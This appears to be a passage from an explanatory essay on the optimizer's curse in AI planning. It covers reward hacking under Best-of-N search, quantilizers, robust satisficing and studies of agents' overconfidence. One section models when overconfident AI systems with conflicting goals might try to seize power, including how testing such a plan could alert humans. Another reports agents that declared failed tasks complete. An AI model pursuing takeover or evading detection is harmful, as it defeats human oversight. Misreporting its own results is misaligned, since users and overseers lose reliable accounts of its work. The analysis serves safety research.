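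The table shows peak accuracy and then accuracy at 512 answers for all three problem sets tested. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K.

| Problems | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

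Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score gave most of the benefit on GSM8K and worked best on the other two sets. As with averaging demonstrations, ignoring an unreliable score worked better than using it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that this reward model was unreliable than that caution lets a planner benefit from a long search.

The penalty requires a modest amount of extra computation. The predictor trains on sample answers that no one has to mark right or wrong, and scoring each candidate takes two more network runs, which can happen in parallel. But the penalty also lowers the score of an answer that is unusual because it is better. The best λ depends on how unreliable the reward model is, which the planner may not know.

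The method also depends on the predictor making large errors on unfamiliar answers. Larger predictors reproduced T about twice as accurately as small ones, but final accuracy was lower, at 78 to 80 percent compared with 81 to 82 percent. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger predictors reproduced unfamiliar answers so well that their errors no longer flagged them. When the predictor learned to reproduce the output of a random network instead of T, final accuracy never exceeded 75 percent.

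### Unsafe plans that look safe

A planner can penalize an error only if it has some sign that the plan is doubtful. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a simulated robot whose control model proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A second simulator scored each sequence for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to this second simulator, such as random shifts of about 10 centimeters in the predicted positions of objects.

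More search still helped on average over 60 tasks. With 75 candidates instead of one, the share of episodes that the robot completed safely rose from 43.8 to 47.0 percent with flawed scoring, and to 49.8 percent with perfect scoring. But the robot also chose more actions that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. One analysis used a stricter rule that removed every action with a predicted violation before choosing from the rest. On the same set of decisions, this rule picked a truly unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75.

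A stricter safety threshold can't remove unsafe actions that the simulator scores as perfectly safe. To catch them, the planner would need a warning from another source, such as a second sensor or a record of where the simulator has been wrong.

### Stopping the search early

If accuracy rises and then falls as search increases, as in Best-of-N when the decline comes late, the planner could stop searching near the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this point the hacking threshold and proposes methods that balance a high score against staying close to the model's usual answers. The threshold differs between problems, and finding it by experiment requires true outcomes for similar tasks.

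A stopping rule that guarantees results won't decline has to stop early in most cases. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested such a rule for programs that optimize an imperfect reward. The rule prevented the decline in every case but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the achievable reward, depending on the environment.

Taking the first acceptable plan does not avoid the curse either. In the normal model with τ and σ equal to 1, suppose the planner stops at the first plan with an estimate above 2. On average, it looks at about 13 plans and accepts one with an estimate of 2.64 but a true value of only 1.32. A planner that needs a plan worth 2 on average would have to set a much higher threshold.

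### Picking at random near the top

A quantilizer ranks plans by estimate and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in the post *New paper* (2015). Her example of the risk in always picking the top-ranked plan is a program that tries to make money on the stock market, even if doing so causes a crash.

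A quantilizer starts from a source of ordinary plans, such as those that people have carried out before. Suppose these plans cause harm that the estimates ignore, and that this harm averages c and is never below zero. The quantilizer picks only from the top fraction q of the plans, which makes each of them 1/q times as likely as before. Its average hidden harm is therefore at most c/q, even if all the harmful plans are in the top fraction. With q at 1 percent, the limit is 100 times the ordinary average.

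Best-of-N has a similar limit. The winner's hidden cost can't exceed the total for all N plans, so it averages at most N · c. But this limit rises with N, while the quantilizer's stays at c/q. Neither limit is reassuring if ordinary plans already carry a serious risk.

The next table gives the directly calculated average true value of a plan chosen from a million. True values have a standard deviation of 1. The errors either are normal with a standard deviation of 1 or follow the heavy-tailed t-distribution from the earlier example.

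| Choice from a million plans | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 3.44 | 0.03 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 1.88 | 0.64 |
| Random plan from the top 5% | 1.46 | 0.91 |

When the errors are normal, picking from the top 1 percent of plans gives up about 45 percent of the value, and picking from the top 5 percent gives up about 58 percent. When the errors are heavy-tailed, either choice recovers most of the achievable value. The right fraction depends on how the errors are distributed, which the planner is unsure about.

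*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea on a grid where a few squares gave a reward of 0.9 and one faulty square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. A Q-learning program spent almost all its time on the faulty square. A quantilizing program collected about the same displayed reward but much more true reward, although its results varied more. The best cutoff depended on the number of good squares.

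Khattar and colleagues tried a softer version, in which the robot picks among all 75 candidates but favors those with higher scores. When the scoring simulator made the arm respond too weakly, safe completion rose from 48.7 to 53.0 percent. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, it rose from 47.8 to 52.2 percent. With errors in object positions, it rose only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent. The first two gains are each about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent. They also tried four settings and highlighted a different one for each kind of error, so selection probably exaggerates the gains.

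### Requiring only a good-enough result

Ben-Haim recommends robust satisficing for planners who have no prior. The planner sets the lowest value it can accept, v, and asks how large the error could be before the plan falls short. If the estimate is V and s is the typical size of its error, the robustness is:

robustness = (V − v)/s

The planner then chooses the plan with the highest robustness. In the earlier example, plan A has an estimate of 10 and an error of 2, while plan B has an estimate of 14 and an error of 10. If the planner needs at least 6, A has a robustness of 2 and B only 0.8. If it needs more than 9, B is more robust, because A has little room left for error. If the planner needs a plan's full estimate, that plan has zero robustness.

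This method replaces the prior with a minimum requirement, but the planner still needs to know how large the errors are. The method also does not correct for selection. When all the errors are the same size, the most robust plan is the one with the highest estimate. Among 100 worthless plans with errors of 1, the winner's robustness averages 2.0 against a requirement of 0.5, although none of the plans meets that requirement.

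### Testing the leading plans

Testing a few plans before committing can reduce both disappointment and regret. In the earlier example of 100 plans with τ and σ equal to 1, the best plan is worth 2.51 on average. Suppose the planner tests some of these plans and chooses among those it tested. It averages the test result with the original estimate if the two are equally noisy, and uses the test result alone if the test is exact.

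| What the planner tests | True value of the chosen plan | Regret | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.77 | 0.73 | 1.77 |
| Top five, with a noisy test | 2.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All 100, with a noisy test | 2.05 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Top five, with an exact test | 2.31 | 0.20 | 0 |

Running a noisy test on each of the top five plans gives most of the improvement that testing a hundred would, because plans far down the list seldom turn out to be the best choice. A planner can also test some of the leading plans more than others. A standard rule for simulations gives each competitor of the current leader a number of runs proportional to (s/d)², where s is the noise of one run and d is the competitor's distance behind the leader, so a plan half as far behind gets four times as many runs.

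The tests have to provide new evidence about the real outcome, so rerunning the simulator that produced the estimates is not enough.

### Carrying out a plan in stages

When a full trial is impractical, the planner can carry out part of the plan, observe the result and plan again. In the earlier example with 20 stages and three equally good options at each, the forecast was too high by 17. After ten stages, the planner would see an average shortfall of about 0.85 per stage, with a standard error of 0.24, and could lower its forecast for the remaining ten by about 8.5. This corrects the forecast, but it improves the remaining choices only if the early results carry information about the later options.

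Replanning also gives the planner new chances to make the same mistake, because observing where an object is does not correct a simulator that mispredicts where it will go next. Khattar and colleagues tested a robot that replanned from its actual situation after every five control steps. But as the number of candidates grew, more episodes contained at least two unsafe actions that the scoring simulator had predicted to be safe.

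Some plans do not allow a useful trial. A half-built bridge can't carry traffic, and a pension reform may take decades to show its effects. Even a small release of a new organism may be irreversible if it spreads. Small trials also tend to miss rare failures. If a plan fails once in 1,000 runs, a trial of 100 runs will miss the failure about 90 percent of the time.

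## Would a far more capable planner be disappointed more or less?

Greater capability could let a planner evaluate more candidate plans, estimate each one more accurately, and devise plans less like anything tried before. Evaluating more plans raises the expected disappointment, and so does considering unfamiliar ones if the planner's model is less reliable for them. More accurate estimates reduce it.

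### More search against better estimates

The table applies the normal model with τ = 1, so that only the size of the error and the number of plans change.

| Number of plans | Standard deviation of the error | Forecast | True value of the chosen plan | Expected disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
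| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 0.51 |

The planner in the bottom row searches a hundred thousand times as many plans as the one in the top row, with half the error. Both should expect a disappointment of 1.09, but the better planner's choice is actually worth four times as much. Its forecast is also more trustworthy, because error makes up a fifth of the forecast instead of half.

A modest gain in accuracy can therefore offset an enormous increase in search. Disappointment grows very slowly with the number of plans, but it is roughly proportional to the square of the error when the error is small. If the planner searched ten billion plans, it would need to cut its error only from 0.5 to 0.43 to keep its disappointment at 1.09. With an error of 0.1 and a million plans, the disappointment would be 0.05.

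A more capable planner should be disappointed less if its estimates are even moderately better. This assumes that its error is equally small for every plan it considers.

### Plans unlike any tried before

Suppose that 100 of the million plans are unlike anything in the planner's experience. Their true values follow the same distribution as the others, but the planner's error in estimating them has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 0.5. The planner then picks one of these 100 almost every time. Its forecast for the chosen plan averages 12.8, but the plan is worth only 0.49 on average, less than half of what the weaker planner gets from ten candidates. If the planner deleted the 100 novel plans, its choice would again be worth 4.35 on average.

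A planner that knew how large its errors were on novel plans could avoid this. It would multiply each novel plan's estimate by 1/26 and each familiar plan's by 4/5, and would almost always choose a familiar plan. But planners learn the size of their errors by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, and a new kind of plan has no past forecasts or outcomes to compare. In the earlier maze experiment, for example, the world model's predictions were much less accurate for plans found by gradient search than for recorded movements.

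If the error instead grows for all the plans together, the capable planner becomes more disappointed than the weak one long before it chooses a worse plan. With a million candidates, its disappointment exceeds the weak planner's 1.09 once its error exceeds 0.5, but its chosen plan is worth less than the weak planner's, which is also worth 1.09, only if the error exceeds about 4.4.

Avoiding everything unfamiliar can also be a mistake, since some untried plans may be outstanding. If the true values of the 100 novel plans had a standard deviation of 4, the planner's pick would be worth 6.3 on average, more than the best familiar choice, but its forecast would still be about 9.8 too high.

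### Planning years ahead

Long-term plans may be hard for any planner to estimate. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra skill at processing information helps less as the time horizon grows. They compare this mainly to weather forecasting, where elaborate models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but far enough ahead nobody can do much better than the seasonal average. They expect companies and countries to be similarly unpredictable, because so many people interact in them. An AI would therefore have a much larger advantage over a human as an engineer than as a chief executive.

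In the normal model, this kind of unpredictability makes the plans' true values more alike. If chance events outweigh the effects of a decision within ten years, a brilliant plan and an ordinary one have nearly the same average outcome. Suppose this lowers τ, the spread of true values, from 1 to 0.2, while the error stays at 0.5. The best-looking of a million plans then has an expected true value of 0.36 instead of 4.35, so the planner gains little from its search, and the expected disappointment roughly doubles, from 1.09 to 2.26.

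Barak and Edelman also doubt that training can prepare an AI system well for long plans. If a system receives a reward only at the end and any step can lead to a dead end, its chance of getting useful feedback falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1 percent risk at each step, about 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. In a game, the system can return to an earlier position and try another move, but this isn't possible in most real situations.

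Their evidence from human careers is weaker. On the Swedish army's entrance tests, heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much. The two authors infer that long-term decisions depend less on this kind of ability. But in the same data, company heads' average score rises with company size, starting at about 0.4 standard deviations above average for the smallest companies. A comparison among people is also weak evidence about a planner far outside the human range.

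Critics of the argument point out that some things accumulate instead of averaging out. Money, technology and trained staff are useful in almost any future, so a planner can pursue them for decades without predicting the details. This seems right, and it means the comparison with weather holds only in part. A planner also might not need a long-term advantage if it could do enough with short-term skills such as hacking. And competing firms could decide to let a planner set their strategy even if its long-term advantage were slight.

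The optimizer's curse is strongest when a planner searches through many strategies for one that seems to work. This bears on an objection from a reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay, who argued that an AI system needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works. Even if such a strategy exists, the planner may pick a different one that only looks as good.

The essay treats GPT-3 as a leading language model, and AI systems have taken on much longer tasks since then. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled every seven months for six years. Training for long tasks has evidently been easier than the exponential argument suggests. But tasks that take hours are still very different from strategies that take years, and code is far easier to test than foreign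 policy.

### Disappointment is not failure

A plan can fall far short of its forecast and still succeed. Suppose a plan needs a true value of at least 2 to succeed, and that τ and σ both equal 1. Given its estimate, a plan's true value is then normally distributed around half that estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

| Number of plans | Typical winning estimate | Average true value | Expected disappointment | Chance of success |
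|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 98% |

The planner with a million candidates is disappointed three times as much but rarely fails. For simplicity, the success rates were calculated with the winning estimate fixed at its average. Letting the estimate vary raises the first rate to about 13 percent and leaves the second at about 98 percent.

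The high success rate also depends on light-tailed errors. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier example, the best-looking of a million plans is worth about as much as a random one, so it would succeed only about 2 percent of the time.

A capable planner can also fail by attempting more. Based on the winning estimate of 6.88, it might take on a project that needs a true value of 5, but the plan would succeed less than 2 percent of the time. With Bayesian shrinkage, the planner would forecast 3.44 and turn the project down. So the curse leads to failure mainly when the planner uses its inflated forecast to decide what to attempt.

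### Would an overconfident system act first?

Some writers on AI risk apply this reasoning to AI systems that might try to seize power from humans. They argue that before any system could succeed, one will probably wrongly predict that it could. If several leading systems have goals that conflict with ours and differ in how well they judge their own abilities, the most overconfident one is likely to try first.

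This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, because many systems judge the same project and the most optimistic one acts. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose every system falls 2 units short of the ability it needs, and each judges its own ability with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single system then has a 2.3 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it can succeed. The chance that at least one system makes this mistake is 11 percent with 5 systems, 68 percent with 50, and nearly 100 percent with 500.

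The same selection affects timing. Suppose ten equally able systems improve by one unit a year, and each acts as soon as it believes it is ready. The largest of their ten errors in judging readiness averages 1.54 units, so the first attempt comes about a year and a half too early, whereas a single system would act at the right time on average.

This calculation is weakest in assuming that the systems' errors are independent. If the 500 systems were copies of one model and all made the same error, the chance of a mistaken attempt would still be only 2.3 percent. Models from different companies also share many errors, as Hossain and colleagues found with AI judges, so 500 systems probably provide fewer than 500 separate chances of a mistaken attempt. But shared overconfidence makes an early attempt more likely. If every system overrates itself by 1 unit on top of its own random error, the chance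 that at least one of five systems makes an attempt rises from 11 to 58 percent.

Competition could also push a system to act early even if it isn't overconfident. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of success now and would have a 90 percent chance in a year, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a rival will act first. Waiting then gives it a 27 percent chance of success, so acting now is slightly better if a failed attempt leaves it no worse off than not trying. An overconfident system that puts its present chance at 60 percent would act now even if it thought a rival had only a 35 percent chance of acting first.

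We have good reasons to expect capable systems to judge themselves better than this. Developers and customers notice when a system falls short of its predictions, and a trading system that overrates its forecasts loses money. This pressure should improve their judgment where results come back quickly, as in advertising or software. But an AI system gets no such practice at seizing power, so it would have to judge a plan to do so using an untested model of how people and governments would respond.

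A capable planner would also know about the optimizer's curse and could leave a safety margin. If each of the 500 systems acted only when its estimate exceeded the required ability by 2 units, the chance of any mistaken attempt would fall to 1.6 percent. But all of them need to do this, because if ten left no margin, the chance would be about 22 percent. A system could also know about the curse without knowing how large its errors are, and then it wouldn't know how large a margin to leave.

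Finally, a planner can wait, test a plan or decline to act. Declining is the most useful option when nobody can test the plan safely, because it doesn't require a better plan. If a system planned to seize power, testing the plan could alert the people it needed to surprise. All three options depend on the system recognizing that it might fail, and researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents do.

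### How well do AI agents predict their own success?

Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three AI models. A second copy of each model estimated the chance that the first copy's work would pass the tests, either before the work began, partway through, or after reading the finished code. The second copy could look through files but not run the tests.

| Model | Forecast three quarters of the way through | Forecast after the work was finished | Actual success |
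|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The optimizer's curse can't explain most of this overconfidence. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99 percent before it had written any code, when it had not yet selected a solution. The forecasts fell partway through, but by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting which runs would succeed.

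The forecasts also did little to identify which attempts would fail. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 after reading the finished code and between 0.53 and 0.64 before any work began, although this difference could be due to chance.

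The forecasts were less inflated when the second copy was asked to look for bugs rather than to judge whether the code was right. With GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell about equally for good and bad code, so the ranking did not improve. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical rescaling of the original forecasts corrected the average much better, but that would still not show which code to reject. With the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts more for bad code, but the improvement in ranking was not statistically significant.

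The models often made the same mistakes. Before the work started, all three gave the same verdict on 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared verdicts were correct. Checking a plan with several models would therefore have given false reassurance.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can decline work they would fail at. They offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The model could solve half of the tasks, so on average it would earn nothing by accepting every contract and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could complete. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

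The models differed greatly in what they learned. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit. Both still expected to succeed more often than they did. Their choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so they lost money mainly because those probabilities were too high. Sonnet got no better at telling which tasks it could do, and earned more mainly because it accepted fewer contracts.

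In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work through 499 real software problems and state their chance of success after every step. All ten were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell, but they used other models and tasks, and had a separate copy of the model make the forecasts.

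More capable models were not consistently less overconfident. On single-step programming tasks, overconfidence fell with capability among the Claude models, but not among the GPT or Llama models. On longer problems, models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest. These results count against the idea that good self-assessment comes automatically with capability, although the models tested are well behind current ones.

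Confidence is a better guide to correctness in long research tasks, but only at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five openly available models answer hard questions by searching the web in up to 80 steps and report their confidence at every step. At the end, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no confidence measure averaged above 0.60.

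Li and colleagues attribute this partly to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87 percent of runs included at least one change, with an average of 8.5 per run. High confidence in a line of search means little if the agent later abandons it. In their experiments, restarting a finished run with low final confidence worked better than interrupting runs midway, but restarting doesn't help when the agent has taken an action it can't undo.

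An agent's report that it has finished is weaker evidence than a confidence figure. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites while AI agents were using them. One agent, for example, returned an item, received a forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order. Four of the six agents that read pages as text reported almost every run complete, but 54 to 85 percent of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 reported about 65 percent of runs complete, and were wrong in 55 and 58 percent of those cases. The altered pages were meant to mislead, so failure rates on ordinary websites are probably lower.

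*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, on 222 tasks and found that their forecasts of how long they would take were mostly too high. People tend to underestimate how long they will take, which is known as the planning fallacy. But an agent can underrate its own speed and still overestimate its chance of success, so these forecasts don't show that the newest models have overcome their overconfidence.

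### Training agents to expect failure

Developers can reward accurate forecasts directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state its confidence at every step of a task, with a reward that depended on whether the whole task succeeded. If the agent states a confidence c, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is 1 − (c − Y)². When the true chance of success is p, this averages:

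1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the agent states, and it is zero when c = p. An agent that always claims to be certain therefore earns less than one that gives the correct probability.

In a simulated household where the agent acted by typing commands, training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent still solved as many tasks. In separate training on recorded runs, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for the household tasks and from 0.46 to 0.85 for online shopping. Part of that gain came from simple clues, because a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79 and 0.80.

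The trained agent mainly learned to recognize difficult tasks, which it could do from the first step. It was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. A planner that compares many plans for one goal needs this second ability, because knowing that the task is hard lowers the forecast for every plan without showing which is best.

Signals other than the agent's own statements may help with this. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the internal activity of three small models and did better than methods based on the models' output. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports improvements on eight sets of tasks from a simple model that examines the whole record of an agent's run. Both methods learn from past runs with known outcomes, so they are probably least reliable on unfamiliar plans,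 where a capable planner's own estimates are also worst.
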